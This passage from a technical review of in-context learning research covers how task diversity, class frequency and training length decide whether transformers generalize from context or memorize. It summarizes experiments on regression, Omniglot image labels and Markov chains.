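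The mathematics also shows that the number of training sequences is the deciding factor in this model. In a simplified version without weight decay, fewer than D² sequences leave some combinations of the weights undetermined by the data. The number of sequences also matters on the scale of D² in the earlier theory, where the error on new tasks peaks when there are about as many sequences as weights. The required number of distinct tasks grows only in proportion to D. So the rise in test loss that Bai and Huang found resembles the way transformers trained on few tasks first approach ridge regression and then move away from it, but it has a different cause.

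Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, separated the two quantities. Each output is a fixed nonlinear function of w·x, and each training sequence uses one of only 24 task vectors w in 32 dimensions. They varied the number of sequences from 288 to 1.2 million and measured the error separately on the 24 training tasks and on new ones. One model applies linear attention to the inputs and then learns a nonlinear function of the result. The other first expands each input into 559 fixed features and then applies linear attention. In the results below, always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

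| Model | Training sequences | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention on the 32 inputs | 36,864 | 0.061 | 0.421 |
| Attention on the 32 inputs | 1,200,000 | 0.046 | 0.354 |
| Attention on 559 features | 36,864 | 0.088 | 0.675 |
| Attention on 559 features | 1,200,000 | 0.037 | 0.657 |

With over 30 times as much data, the error on new tasks barely improved, and the theory predicts that it would stay at about 0.36 and 0.67 even with unlimited sequences, so more data cannot make up for missing tasks here. The 559-feature model does better on the training tasks but much worse on new ones. This fits the idea of empty directions, since 24 tasks fill at most 24 of its 559 directions, compared with 24 of 32 for the other model. The dimension in "tasks per dimension" is therefore the dimension in which the model represents the tasks, which can be much larger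 than the number of inputs. These results concern the number of sequences and do not show the loss on new tasks rising during a training run.

### Widening the region that tasks come from

In all the experiments described so far, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers on tasks from one part of the task space and tested them on the rest. Each task is a vector of length 1 in ten dimensions, so it is a point on the surface of a sphere. The training tasks come from a cap, which contains every point within a chosen angle of a fixed pole. An angle of 15° gives a small patch around the pole, 90° gives half the sphere and 180° gives all of it.

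In the main experiment, each model received a new task from the cap in every sequence, so the number of tasks was effectively unlimited. Each sequence had 50 examples, five times the number needed to determine the task exactly when there is no noise. Goddard and colleagues trained 12 transformers with 10 layers each, one for every cap angle from 15° to 180° in steps of 15°. They tested each model on narrow bands of tasks at increasing angles from the pole, up to the opposite side of the sphere.

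Models trained on caps narrower than about 120° were specialists that did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it, although those trained on caps of 45° or more had some ability beyond the edge. From about 120° upwards, the error was low and nearly the same at every angle from the pole, even for tasks directly opposite it. With noise of variance 0.25, this change came at about 135°. Because they specialized, models trained on narrow caps beat ordinary least squares on tasks inside the cap when the context held only a few examples.

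These angles leave little of the task space unseen in ten dimensions, where most of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator. By direct calculation, a cap of 120° covers about 94% of the surface, and a cap of 135° covers more than 99%. The models therefore generalized to the last few per cent of the task space after training on nearly all of it. However, the threshold stayed near 120° when Goddard and colleagues changed the number of dimensions, and in three dimensions a cap of that size covers only 75% of the surface. The angle therefore predicts the change better than the covered share does, though steps of 15° locate the threshold only roughly.

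Generalizing to even a small unseen region is surprising in Bayesian terms, because a predictor that is optimal for the training distribution gives no probability to tasks outside the cap. Its estimate is an average of vectors from the cap, and no such average can reach the opposite pole. The transformers did better than this predictor on the far side of the sphere. Raventós and colleagues had found the same kind of departure from the optimal predictor with a finite set of tasks. Goddard and colleagues could not say what prior would produce their results.

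To see how width interacts with the number of tasks, they trained 480 more models, with every combination of 12 cap angles and 10 task counts from 4 to 2,048, four times over. The results fall into three regimes:

- With too few tasks, models failed on new tasks both inside and outside the cap.
- With many tasks from a narrow cap, models succeeded inside the cap and failed outside it.
- With many tasks from a wide cap, they succeeded everywhere.

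A wider cap required more training tasks for good results even inside the cap, presumably because the same number of tasks covers it more thinly. Success outside the cap also depended on both the cap's width and the number of tasks. A diverse training set therefore needs tasks from a wide region, and more than a handful of them.

The boundary between the regimes is set at a hundredth of the largest possible error. It doesn't show what further training would do, so success with 2,048 tasks in ten dimensions is compatible with a much higher threshold under the definition of Raventós and colleagues. The number of layers also affects the two thresholds differently. Goddard and colleagues found the change near 120° with 2, 3 and 10 layers, whereas adding layers to a small model raised the threshold number of tasks.

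### The directions that tasks span

A region can also be narrow because it lacks some directions. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) drew training tasks from several low-dimensional subspaces. In three dimensions, for example, half the tasks might lie along the first axis and half along the second. A task on the diagonal between these axes never occurs in training, but it lies in their span, meaning it is a sum of vectors from the training subspaces. A task along the third axis lies outside the span.

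For a single layer of linear attention with long contexts, Kwon and colleagues proved that the error on any task in the span falls to the noise variance, the lowest possible value. If the test tasks instead come from a subspace tilted out of the span by an angle θ, the error is

q sin²θ + σ²

where q is the dimension of the span and σ² the noise variance. The reason is the same as for the empty directions in the earlier theory: the matrix A recovers the part of the task that lies in the span and discards the rest. What looks like generalization to unseen tasks is then a consequence of having seen all the directions that make them up.

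Kwon and colleagues checked the prediction on a six-layer transformer with the GPT-2 architecture, using two five-dimensional subspaces of a 20-dimensional space. As the context grew, the error approached zero for tasks between the two subspaces but levelled off well above zero for tasks outside their span. The same pattern appeared when they replaced the linear functions with curves. Models trained on separate multiples of three cosine curves could predict sums of the three, while models trained on only one curve could not. Kwon and colleagues conclude that tasks outside the span are a fundamental limit for in-context learning. Their evidence is strong for linear attention, but for full transformers it consists of a few experiments like these.

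The span also cannot explain the results of Goddard and colleagues, although Kwon and colleagues present their account as a way to unify such findings. Even a cap of 15° spans all ten dimensions. If only the span mattered, every model in that experiment should have worked on the whole sphere, given the long noise-free contexts, but those trained on caps below 120° did not. The two sets of tasks also differ in symmetry, which may matter. The subspace tasks are centred on zero, so every direction occurs with both signs, while in a cap narrower than 90° no task points away from the pole. Covering the span looks necessary in these experiments, but it is not sufficient for a full transformer.

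Diversity can also change how fast a model learns. Transformers often go through a long plateau, in which the loss hardly moves, before they start to learn in context. Kwon and colleagues compared tasks from two overlapping subspaces with tasks spread evenly over the same span. The directions that both subspaces share occur twice as often as the others, so linear attention learns them first, and the remaining directions follow quickly. In their approximate calculation, overlap shortens the slowest phase by up to 17%, and without overlap there is no gain. Goddard and colleagues' models with narrow caps also first learned what their training tasks had in common, initially using only the part of each input that lay along the pole.

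### Classification and nonlinear tasks

Goddard and colleagues repeated their cap experiment with a classification problem, in which the output is 1 or 0 depending on which side of a plane the input falls. The change from specialist to general models came at about 135°. When the task was a small neural network with 12 parameters, the change came at about 60° if they drew all the parameters from one sphere, and at about 135° if they drew each layer's parameters from its own sphere. The change therefore also occurs outside linear regression, but its location depends on how one describes the tasks. For a neural network, there is no single natural way to measure the distance between two tasks.

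The number of tasks was already known to matter outside regression. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained transformers and other networks on many tasks so that the networks would themselves become learning procedures. Some networks learned a procedure that generalizes, some learned one that memorizes, and some failed to learn any procedure. Changing the number of tasks, the size of the network or the training method could move a network from one outcome to another. The total number of weights limited the networks less than the amount of memory they could use for the next prediction. A threshold in the number of tasks therefore depends on the network and training method as much as on the data.

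Classification tasks can also be diverse in ways that regression vectors cannot. In the image experiments, whether a transformer memorizes or learns in context depends partly on how often a class recurs within a sequence (burstiness) and how unequal the classes' overall frequencies are.

### What each measure tests

The measures differ in what the experimenter holds fixed and in the kind of new task that counts as success.

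| Measure of diversity | Held fixed | Varied | New tasks in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | The distribution of tasks, the dimension and the number of training sequences | How many vectors the training set contains | New vectors from the same distribution |
| Tasks per dimension | Examples per dimension and training sequences per squared dimension | The ratio of tasks to dimensions | New vectors from the same distribution |
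| Sequences with one task each | The dimension and the length of the context | The number of sequences, and with it the number of tasks | New vectors from the same distribution |
| Width of the region | The length of the vectors, with a new task in every sequence | The angle of the cap | Vectors outside the cap |
| Subspaces | The span of all the training tasks | Which directions occur together, and how many the subspaces share | Vectors between the subspaces or outside their span |

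A training set can score high on one measure of diversity and low on another. A million vectors from a 15° cap of the sphere in ten dimensions span the whole space, but a transformer trained on them would probably fail on vectors from the far side of the sphere. Twenty random vectors in ten dimensions are enough for linear attention to start generalizing, but a full transformer with enough data would memorize them. Turnbull and Simon argue that the shape of the distribution within its region matters more than the number of tasks, and none of these measures captures that shape.

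## In-context learning that appears and then fades

In regression, a transformer trained on few tasks moves towards the generalizing predictor early in training and away from it later. Similarly, in image classification, a transformer first learns to read labels from its context, then slowly loses this ability and comes to rely on its weights, even though reading the context gives the right answer on every training sequence. The timing depends on the number of image classes, how often each one recurs and how well the network can match one image with another, and in some settings the ability does not fade.

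### One training set, two strategies

The images come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn once by 20 different people. Each character is one class. A training sequence has eight labelled images followed by a query, the image whose label the model must predict. Three of the eight images come from the query's class, and another three come from a single different class so that the model can't succeed by giving the most common label in the sequence. Researchers call sequences with such repeated classes bursty.

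In training, copying a label from the context and recalling it from the weights give the same answers, but two kinds of test sequence can distinguish them. The test for in-context learning shows four images from each of two classes and randomly assigns the labels 0 and 1 to those classes in each sequence, so a model can beat chance only by using the context. Chance is 50% because scoring compares only the outputs for 0 and 1. The test for in-weights learning keeps the training labels but leaves the query's class out of the context, so the model has no correct label to copy. With 1,600 classes, chance is 1 in 1,600.

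Both tests differ from the training data in ways that can hide a model's abilities. The in-context test uses the labels 0 and 1, which were already paired with two characters in training, so the model has to override those associations. In the in-weights test, the correct label is missing from the context, whereas a bursty training sequence always contains it. A model that has learned to rely on finding the label there can fail this test even if it has stored a good deal about the characters.

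If a task is a rule that holds throughout a sequence, the standard training data contain only one task, because the labelling of the characters never changes. In regression with a single task vector, a predictor that had memorized the vector would ignore the examples in its context. Transformers still learn to use the context here, probably because one copying rule works for every class, while recall requires a separate association for each. The diversity that matters in this problem is therefore mainly the number of classes and how rarely each occurs.

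### Data that favour in-context learning

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for the properties of training data that lead to in-context learning. They took their candidate properties from natural language, where words occur in clusters, most words are rare and the same word can mean different things. They trained 12-layer transformers for 500,000 steps and tested in-context learning on characters that had never appeared in training.

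They first mixed bursty sequences with sequences of images drawn at random from all classes. A larger share of bursty sequences gave more in-context learning and less in-weights learning. This is expected because, with 1,600 classes, a random context of eight images contains the query's class in only about one of every 200 sequences. In the rest, copying fails and only recall can lower the loss.

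Bursty training data also needed a large number of classes to produce in-context learning. When 90% of sequences were bursty, raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Each class recurs less often when there are more classes, but this does not fully explain the decline in in-weights learning, because even after the same number of exposures to each class, the model with 1,600 classes had learned fewer of the labels. Rotating and flipping the characters to make 12,800 classes strengthened in-context learning further. This last result is harder to interpret, because some characters look the same after a rotation or a flip and so end up with several labels.

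In another experiment, each class had several possible labels, and each sequence used one of them consistently. In-context learning increased with the number of labels per class. Of all the changes to the data, this one is closest to adding tasks in the regression sense, because with two labels per class, the four classes in a bursty context allow 16 labellings of the same images. A model that recalls a class's labels from training can then only narrow the answer to two, but it can still find the right one by copying the label from the context.

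Chan and colleagues were surprised to find that in-context learning was weakest when each class consisted of a single image, and that it became stronger when they added random noise to the pixels or used all 20 drawings. Variation within a class makes both strategies harder, but it evidently hampered recall more. Copying then requires matching two different drawings of a character, and recall requires linking all the drawings to one label.

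In these experiments every class was equally common, and no model kept both abilities. Natural language has a few very common words and a long tail of rare ones. A Zipfian distribution describes this pattern. The probability of the class with rank r is proportional to 1/r^α, so a larger exponent α means more skew, and an exponent of 0 makes all classes equally common. By this formula, with 12,800 classes, the ten most common make up about 29% of the data at an exponent of 1 and about 94% at an exponent of 2.

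At an exponent of 0, the transformer learned in context and showed no in-weights learning. High exponents reversed this result. At an exponent of 1, it did well on both tests, recalling the labels of the ten most common classes and copying labels for new characters. It did not memorize the rare classes at any exponent. Word frequencies in many languages also follow a distribution with an exponent of about 1, which may help explain why language models can both recall facts and learn from a prompt. Chan and colleagues caution that the best exponent could differ under other training conditions. Their model also had some trouble choosing between in-context and in-weights learning. When it could answer with any label, it often gave one that was not in the context, although it did well when restricted to the two labels that were.

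The type of network also mattered. Chan and colleagues trained LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks on the same data, in 60 runs with different training settings, and none beat chance at in-context learning. But in Xie and colleagues' experiments, an LSTM learned in context better than transformers did. Their task was to infer one of five concepts from a stretch of text, which requires only a running summary. Chan and colleagues' task was to copy a label, which requires comparing the query with each earlier image, and attention does this directly.

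### Fifty million steps

Chan and colleagues had noticed that in-context learning could decline during training when some sequences were not bursty. Copying cannot answer those sequences, so a shift towards recall is unsurprising. Singh and colleagues made every sequence bursty, so that copying was always sufficient, and trained for up to 50 million steps instead of 500,000. Their model had 12 layers and 64-number vectors, and their data had 1,600 classes with 20 images each.

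In-context accuracy rose, peaked after the point where the earlier experiments had stopped, and then fell until the model could no longer learn in context. Over the same period, in-weights accuracy rose slowly and the training loss kept falling. Someone who stopped training at 500,000 steps would have seen only the rise in in-context accuracy and might have concluded that the ability was permanent.

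The fade is not overfitting to particular sequences, because the model almost never saw the same sequence twice. At 32 sequences per step, the longest runs used 1.6 billion of the more than 10²⁷ possible sequences. Only the labelling repeated, and each class was the query about a million times in a full run, which gives even slow memorization plenty of opportunity.

Singh and colleagues then varied the model and the data.

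| Change | Peak of in-context accuracy | Fade |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No clear trend | About as fast |
| Longer internal vectors | Higher | Slower |
| More classes | Higher | Slower |
| 20 images per class instead of 10 | Higher | Faster |
| 160 images per class instead of 20 | Lower | Faster |
| Zipfian data, exponent 1 | Much later | Slower |
| Zipfian data, exponent 2 | In-context learning never appears | None to observe |

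Adding layers does little to prevent in-context learning from fading, and an 18-layer model even had a lower peak than a 12-layer one. The total amount of material to memorize is also a poor predictor of the outcome. Two datasets each contained 256,000 image-label pairs, one with 12,800 classes of 20 images and the other with 1,600 classes of 160 images. In-context learning reached a higher peak and faded more slowly with 12,800 classes. Each class occurs only an eighth as often in that dataset, which slows recall. Drawings of the same character also share features that make them easier to recall, so 160 drawings of one character are probably much easier to store than 20 drawings each of eight characters.

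An exponent of 1 therefore looks less like a stable balance than it did after 500,000 steps. Singh and colleagues again found both abilities in the same network at this exponent, but mainly because the skew delayed the peak of in-context learning and slowed its decline. Stopping training at the right moment was the only effective way they found to keep both.

To move a little closer to language, the researchers replaced the images with the vectors that LLaMA language models use to represent tokens. They grouped similar tokens into 3,200 classes of five and made two such datasets from each of four LLaMA models. In-context learning was harder to obtain with these data, and from one random starting point it never appeared. When it did appear, it always faded, and sooner than it had with images. The sequences still consisted of items and labels, however, so these results are only weak evidence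 about training on ordinary text.

### Penalizing large weights

L2 regularization adds a constant times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss. Like weight decay, it favours solutions with smaller weights. As Singh and colleagues increased the constant, in-context learning faded more slowly, and eventually it did not fade at all for as long as they trained. They infer that the circuit for in-context learning has smaller weights than the one for recall. This fits the regression results of Raventós and colleagues, where transformers trained with more weight decay needed fewer training tasks to generalize.

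The regularized models, however, showed little or no in-weights learning, and any that did appear could fade. Their training loss also levelled off at a higher value. When the regularization constant was above 0.0001, in-context learning faded again and in-weights accuracy never rose, which suggests that the network had too little freedom to learn either strategy well. A language model has to store many facts and also learn from its prompt, so a penalty that preserves one ability by removing the other would not be enough.

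Singh and colleagues also used weight decay to find which part of the network causes the fade. When they applied it only to the attention layers, in-context learning still faded. Applying it only to the MLPs, or only to the network that converts images into vectors, reduced the fade. Earlier work had found that MLPs store factual associations, so limiting this storage seems to preserve in-context learning.

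They suspected that the two strategies compete for space in the residual stream, the running sum through which layers pass information. The slower fade in models with longer vectors is consistent with this, but longer vectors could also make a network better at in-context learning. To check, they trained models on data that only one strategy could solve. Longer vectors consistently improved recall but did not consistently improve in-context learning. If the fade depended only on how well a model could carry out each strategy, models with longer vectors should have switched to recall sooner. Their slower fade therefore supports competition, although nobody had yet observed it inside a network.

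### What replaces in-context learning

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the fade in a network small enough to analyze in detail. It had two attention layers, each with eight heads (attention units with their own weights), and no MLPs. The fade can evidently happen without MLPs, though they may speed it up in larger models. There were 12,800 classes, and each sequence had two labelled images and a query from the same class as one of them.

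In this network, a restricted form of recall replaced in-context learning. The network has stored which label goes with which character, but it uses this information only to choose among the labels in the context. Singh and colleagues call this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning, shortened here to constrained recall. In the following examples, the query is always an X. The training label of X is 24, and the training label of Y is 25.

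| Sequence | Context | In-context learning | Ordinary recall | Constrained recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X 24, Y 25 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| New labels | X 0, Y 1 | 0 | 24 | A guess between 0 and 1 |
| Image and label both absent | A 7, B 9 | No match | 24 | No suitable label |
| Label present with the wrong image | A 24, B 9 | No match | 24 | 24 |
| Swapped labels | X 25, Y 24 | 25 | 24 | 24 |

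At the end of training, the network chose the correct label from the two in the context 98.7% of the time when that label was paired with the wrong image. When the correct label was absent from the context, the network's accuracy across all 12,800 labels was 0.08%, even in a run 16 times as long. When the labels were swapped, it gave the label from training. Together, these three results fit constrained recall but neither of the other strategies.

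They also help explain the earlier experiments, in which in-weights accuracy rose very slowly while in-context accuracy fell. The standard in-weights test leaves the correct label out of the context, so it misses constrained recall. Singh and colleagues (2023) had found that models did better at recall when the correct label appeared somewhere in the context. With swapped labels, their models with 1,600 classes never followed the context more than half the time, even near the peak of in-context learning, while models with 12,800 classes exceeded that level for a while. The choice of test therefore affects when in-context learning seems to start fading and how strong it seems to have been.

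### Parts that the two strategies share

This network learns in context through a two-layer arrangement that researchers call an induction circuit. At each label, heads in the first layer attend to the preceding image and copy information about it to the label's position. At the query, heads in the second layer use this information to attend to the label whose image best matches the query, and pass that label on.

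Constrained recall uses the same second-layer heads. In the first layer, heads at each label stop attending to the preceding image and attend to the label itself. The second layer still compares the query with what the first layer has written at each label and copies the best-matching label, but the match now depends on which character went with that label in training. Singh and colleagues (2025) believe that the first layer converts each label into something like a typical image of its class, but they could not verify this directly.

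They tested the account by swapping weights between points in the same training run. Giving the network its final second-layer weights at every earlier point made almost no difference to its behaviour, apart from a short initial period, so the second layer had reached its final function before the network changed strategy. When they instead froze the first layer at a given point, the network's strategy stopped changing from then on. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between attention patterns and accuracy, because it shows that changes in the first layer cause the switch.

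Sharing a layer helps explain why in-context learning appears at all, even though it later fades. Singh and colleagues trained the same network on data with random labels that were consistent only within each sequence, so only in-context learning could work. The network got stuck on a long plateau, but it learned quickly when its second layer was fixed to the weights from the end of a standard run. In-context learning therefore emerged more easily when it was not the only way to solve the problem.

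The weights from the end of a standard run might have helped only because the network had once learned in context. To rule this out, the researchers trained another network on data that could be solved by constrained recall but not by in-context learning, then used its second layer in the same way. Second layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences allowed in-context learning to develop, while earlier and later ones did not. A network learning constrained recall evidently passes through a stage that also suits in-context learning.

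The order of events also matters. When they moved this second network to standard bursty data early in its training, in-context learning appeared and then faded as usual, but it never appeared if they waited until constrained recall had fully formed. This may be why too few classes prevent in-context learning. With 1,600 classes and five images per class, the small network never learned in context, presumably because constrained recall developed too fast.

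Experiments contradicted two simpler explanations. In-context learning was not a necessary step towards constrained recall, since blocking first-layer attention to the preceding image prevented in-context learning but left constrained recall almost unaffected. Nor did in-context learning depend on the initial weights happening to contain most of an induction circuit. When Singh and colleagues removed the three first-layer heads that had served in-context learning and trained again from the same starting point, other heads took over after a slight delay.

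### The remaining error in copying

Singh and colleagues condensed this account into a small mathematical model with four vectors, a, b, c and d, that gradient descent has to learn. Asterisks mark their correct values. The loss is

(E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α‖a ⊗ d‖²

with E₁ = ‖a\* ⊗ b\* ⊗ c\* − a ⊗ b ⊗ c‖² and E₂ = ‖d\* ⊗ b\* ⊗ c\* − d ⊗ b ⊗ c‖².

E₁ is the error of in-context learning, and E₂ is the error of constrained recall. The symbol ⊗ forms every product of the vectors' entries, so each error becomes small only when all three of its vectors are right at the same time. Both errors depend on b and c, which represent the shared second layer. The vectors a and d represent the two possible functions of the first layer, and the last term penalizes having both at once. Constrained recall takes longer to learn because d has 160 entries and a has 20.

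The constant μ determines whether in-context learning lasts. If μ is zero, reducing E₁ to zero removes the first term, so nothing drives the model to learn d and in-context learning persists. If μ is positive, a loss of μ × E₂ remains even after in-context learning is perfect, and only learning d can remove it. As d grows, the last term returns a to zero. In simulations, in-context learning appeared and then faded with μ = 0.1 but persisted with μ = 0.

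In the transformer, μ would correspond to a small, permanent disadvantage of copying. In 2023, Singh and colleagues suggested that this disadvantage arises because attention spreads some weight over every position. A label copied from the context therefore gets a probability slightly below 1, so better recall can still lower the loss. Copying also has to match the query with a different drawing each time, whereas constrained recall matches it with a fixed label.

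To test this reasoning, Singh and colleagues made the relevant context image identical to the query, but kept 20 drawings per class across the training data so that recall was no easier than before. In-context learning then appeared and persisted in the two-layer network. When they made the same change in the 12-layer setting from 2023, in-context learning also showed no sign of decline. The larger experiment is less conclusive, because in-context learning had not completely faded by the end of the comparison run with different drawings.

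This is compatible with the finding that variation within a class promotes in-context learning, because the two results concern different kinds of variation. When the drawings of a character vary between sequences, it is harder to store a label for every drawing, which holds back recall. Copying, however, is less exact when the query differs from the drawings in its context. Data therefore favour in-context learning on both counts when each class has many drawings but the query exactly matches one in its context.

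In-context learning can also return after it fades, as it did when Singh and colleagues added MLPs to the two-layer network and trained it on 12,800 classes with five images each. A fade in a finite training run therefore does not prove that the ability is permanently lost.

### When recall should win

A different team, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, asked when one should expect a fade. Their theoretical model leaves out the circuits and combines two ready-made predictors:

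f = αg + (1 − α)h

The in-weights predictor g uses only the query and learns a separate answer for each possible input. The in-context predictor h takes a weighted average of the labels in the context, giving more weight to labels whose inputs resemble the query. The gate α lies between 0 and 1 and can vary by input. Ideally, it selects whichever predictor has the lower expected error on new data.

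More training examples of an input improve g, but they cannot remove the error that irrelevant labels cause in h. Suppose that the context has L pairs, k of which have the wrong label, and that there are C possible labels. Chan and colleagues prove that the loss of h is at least

k(1 − εC) / (k + (L − k)e^(2√B)) + ε(C − 1)

Here ε is a small probability that h assigns to every label to keep the loss finite when the right label is absent. B limits how strongly h can favour similar inputs, so a larger B allows sharper attention.

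In an example with eight pairs (five of them irrelevant), ten possible labels, ε = 0.001 and B = 1, the loss of h is at least 0.191, however long training lasts. For g, Chan and colleagues use a standard estimator that gives the correct label a probability of (N + 1/2) / (N + C/2) after N examples of an input whose label never varies. After 21 examples, this probability is 0.827 and the loss is 0.190, so the gate should switch to recall by the 21st example at the latest. With sharper attention (B = 9), the bound falls to 0.013 and g needs about 340 examples to get below it, so the switch still happens in this case, but later.

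A model's error on new data is not available during training, but each training example counts as new data until the model learns from it. Chan and colleagues prove that common gradient-based methods can learn a nearly optimal gate from the errors measured at that point, provided that g and h also learn suitably.

For the image experiments, the theory implies that recall should replace in-context learning on common classes first and rare classes later, so the network has both abilities for a period, as on Zipfian data. In-context learning should fade when recall ends up more accurate, for instance because some contexts contain nothing relevant. It should persist when recall cannot match its accuracy. If both strategies can be perfect, as on purely bursty data, whether in-context learning fades depends on small differences in how well the network carries out each strategy, which the theory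 alone does not predict.

Label noise can favor either copying or recall. Suppose there are two possible labels, and each input has a main label but takes the other one with probability p, where p is below one half. If the context and the query always have the same label, copying makes no errors, while recall is wrong with probability p. If the noise affects the two labels independently, copying is wrong whenever they differ, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). For p = 0.1, copying is then wrong 18% of the time and recall 10%.

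### Cases without a fade

Chan and colleagues checked the theory on artificial data with five common and five rare classes. Each class had a typical vector of 64 numbers, and each input was a noisy copy of its class's vector. The context held one labelled pair, which belonged to the query's class 90% of the time. They trained small two-layer transformers on between 64 and about a million examples, usually for the same number of steps. Most of these experiments therefore show the effect of more data, and only a few follow a single model over a very long run.

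With moderate noise, in-context learning declined as the number of examples grew, sooner for common classes than for rare ones. With 95 rare classes instead of five, it lasted longer but still faded. When the standard deviation of the noise was doubled from 0.2 to 0.4, it did not fade at any amount of data. A comparison model trained only on irrelevant contexts had to rely on recall, while one trained only on relevant contexts could copy or recall. At the higher noise level, the first model never became as accurate as the second, so the persistence of in-context learning is what the theory predicts.

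A recurrent network, the GRU, followed the same general pattern in these tests, although recurrent networks failed in the experiments of Chan and colleagues (2022). These tests were much easier, because the network had to remember only one pair instead of searching through eight.

The more revealing case has no input noise and a context that is always relevant, so both strategies can be perfect, as in the experiments of Singh and colleagues. In-context learning had not faded after millions of steps on the artificial data. On Omniglot images with two pairs in the context, it weakened after a few million steps but did not disappear. The result on the artificial data is a counterexample to the usual view, given in *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), a study of in-context classification, that a model with both options learns in context first and gradually switches to its weights.

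The results may differ between the two datasets because copying takes more work in one than in the other. With a single relevant pair, the network only has to repeat the one label it sees, whereas with two it has to compare images to find the matching pair. Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest that the relative difficulty of the two strategies decides the outcome. The exact-match experiment of Singh and colleagues is consistent with this, since making the match trivial also preserved in-context learning. The datasets differ in many other respects, though, including the number of classes and the type of input.

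Chan and colleagues trained on Omniglot with 20 characters made common and the other 1,603 rare. As expected, in-context learning appeared and then faded for the rare characters but never appeared for the common ones. Each rare character occurred about 200 times over 100,000 steps, while each common character occurred that often within roughly the first 200 steps. The model therefore learned to recall the common characters before it could learn to copy their labels from the context.

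One Omniglot result goes against the theory. With very strong noise in the images, the model trained only on irrelevant contexts never reached a lower error than the model trained only on relevant ones, yet the transformer trained on mixed data still lost its in-context learning as the number of examples grew. Based on the accuracy of the two separate models, it should have kept learning in context. The theory assumes that the predictors are separate and that the gate can be set independently for each input, whereas in a transformer they share weights. If the gate has to vary smoothly between similar inputs, as Chan and colleagues note, a switch to recall where the context is irrelevant could spread to inputs where copying still works better. They did not test whether this explains the result with noisy images.

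## The circuits that memorize and the circuits that generalize

The regression experiments compare a transformer's predictions with two formulas but don't show how the network computes those predictions. Researchers did find the circuits in the image experiments, but those networks memorized a label for each character, not a set of tasks. Markov chains let researchers study the circuits of a network that can either memorize tasks or generalize, as in regression. A transformer trained on a finite set of chains can identify which stored chain produced its context, or it can estimate a new chain from the context alone, and two layers are enough for either. Both computations start by pairing each state with the one before it. In the second layer, a generalizing network selects the pairs that matter for the current state, while a memorizing network averages all the pairs into a summary of the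 task.

### Predicting the next state of a chain

A Markov chain with ten states is defined by a table of 100 probabilities, one for each possible step from one state to the next. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) drew between 4 and 2,048 such tables at random, each representing one task, and kept them fixed throughout training. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict every next state in sequences of 512 states, each generated from one of the tables. As in regression, the tasks recur during training, but each sequence is newly generated.

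In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the circuits using the same problem, with 256 states per sequence. They write K for the number of training chains.

A predictor for this problem can either memorize the training chains or generalize. In either case, it can base its predictions on how often each state occurs in the context or on how often each state follows another. These two choices give four strategies.

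An example with two states, A and B, shows how far apart their predictions can be. Suppose there are two training chains:

- Chain P goes from A to B with probability 0.1 and from B to A with probability 0.3, so in the long run it spends 3/4 of its time in A.
- Chain Q goes from A to B with probability 0.8 and from B to A with probability 0.4, so it spends 1/3 of its time in A.

The context is A B A A B A B A, and the predictor must give the probability that B comes next.

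| Strategy | Evidence in the context | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Generalize from single states | 3 of the 8 states are B | (3 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.40 |
| Generalize from pairs | B followed A 3 times out of 4 | (3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 0.67 |
| Memorize from single states | The state counts favour P by 3 to 1 | 0.27 |
| Memorize from pairs | The transitions favour Q by 120 to 1 | 0.79 |

The generalizing strategies add 1 to each count, which is the effect of assuming beforehand that all probabilities are equally likely. The memorizing strategies first work out how well each stored chain explains the context. From single states, P's score is the product of its long-run shares, (3/4)⁵ × (1/4)³, and Q's is (1/3)⁵ × (2/3)³. From pairs, the scores are products of transition probabilities, multiplied by the long-run share of the first state:

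P: 3/4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 × 0.3³

Q: 1/3 × 0.8³ × 0.2 × 0.4³

The prediction is then the average of the two stored probabilities of going from A to B, weighted by these scores. The frequencies of single states suggest the wrong chain here, P, because A is the more common state, as it usually is in P. But P would rarely go from A to B three times in so short a sequence.

All four strategies are forms of Bayesian inference. The memorizing ones use a prior over only the training chains, like dMMSE in regression, while the generalizing ones use a prior over all possible chains, like ridge regression. On a new chain, the memorizing strategies therefore fail as dMMSE does, by settling on a training chain instead.

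On training chains, memorizing from pairs is the best of the four because it needs less context. Gibson and colleagues calculated how each ideal predictor improves with sequence length when there are 128 chains of ten states. Memorizing from pairs is close to its best after about 100 states, and memorizing from single states after about 1,000. Generalizing from pairs catches up with the best predictor only at around 10,000 states. Identifying one of 128 chains takes seven bits of information, whereas estimating a full table requires many visits to every state.

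### A map of the four strategies

Park and colleagues trained transformers on different numbers of chains and examined each one at many points in training, so they could map its behavior by training time and number of chains. They tested whether a model relied on pairs by shuffling the states in its context, which keeps the frequency of each state but destroys the information in the transitions. If the predictions changed a lot, the model was using pairs. They tested whether a model had memorized its tasks by giving it sequences from a new chain and working out the transition table its predictions implied. They then compared this table with the training tables and with an equally large set of new random ones. A memorizing model's table should be closer to the training set, and a generalizing model's should be about equally close to both.

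The map has four regions, one for each strategy. Models memorize when trained on few chains and generalize when trained on many, and with enough training and enough chains they come to use pairs. Among models trained for 839 steps, the error on new chains dropped abruptly at around 64 training chains, and beyond that it was almost the same as the error on training chains. With 128 training chains, the error on both new and training chains fell sharply at about 600 steps, then rose again on new chains but not on training chains.

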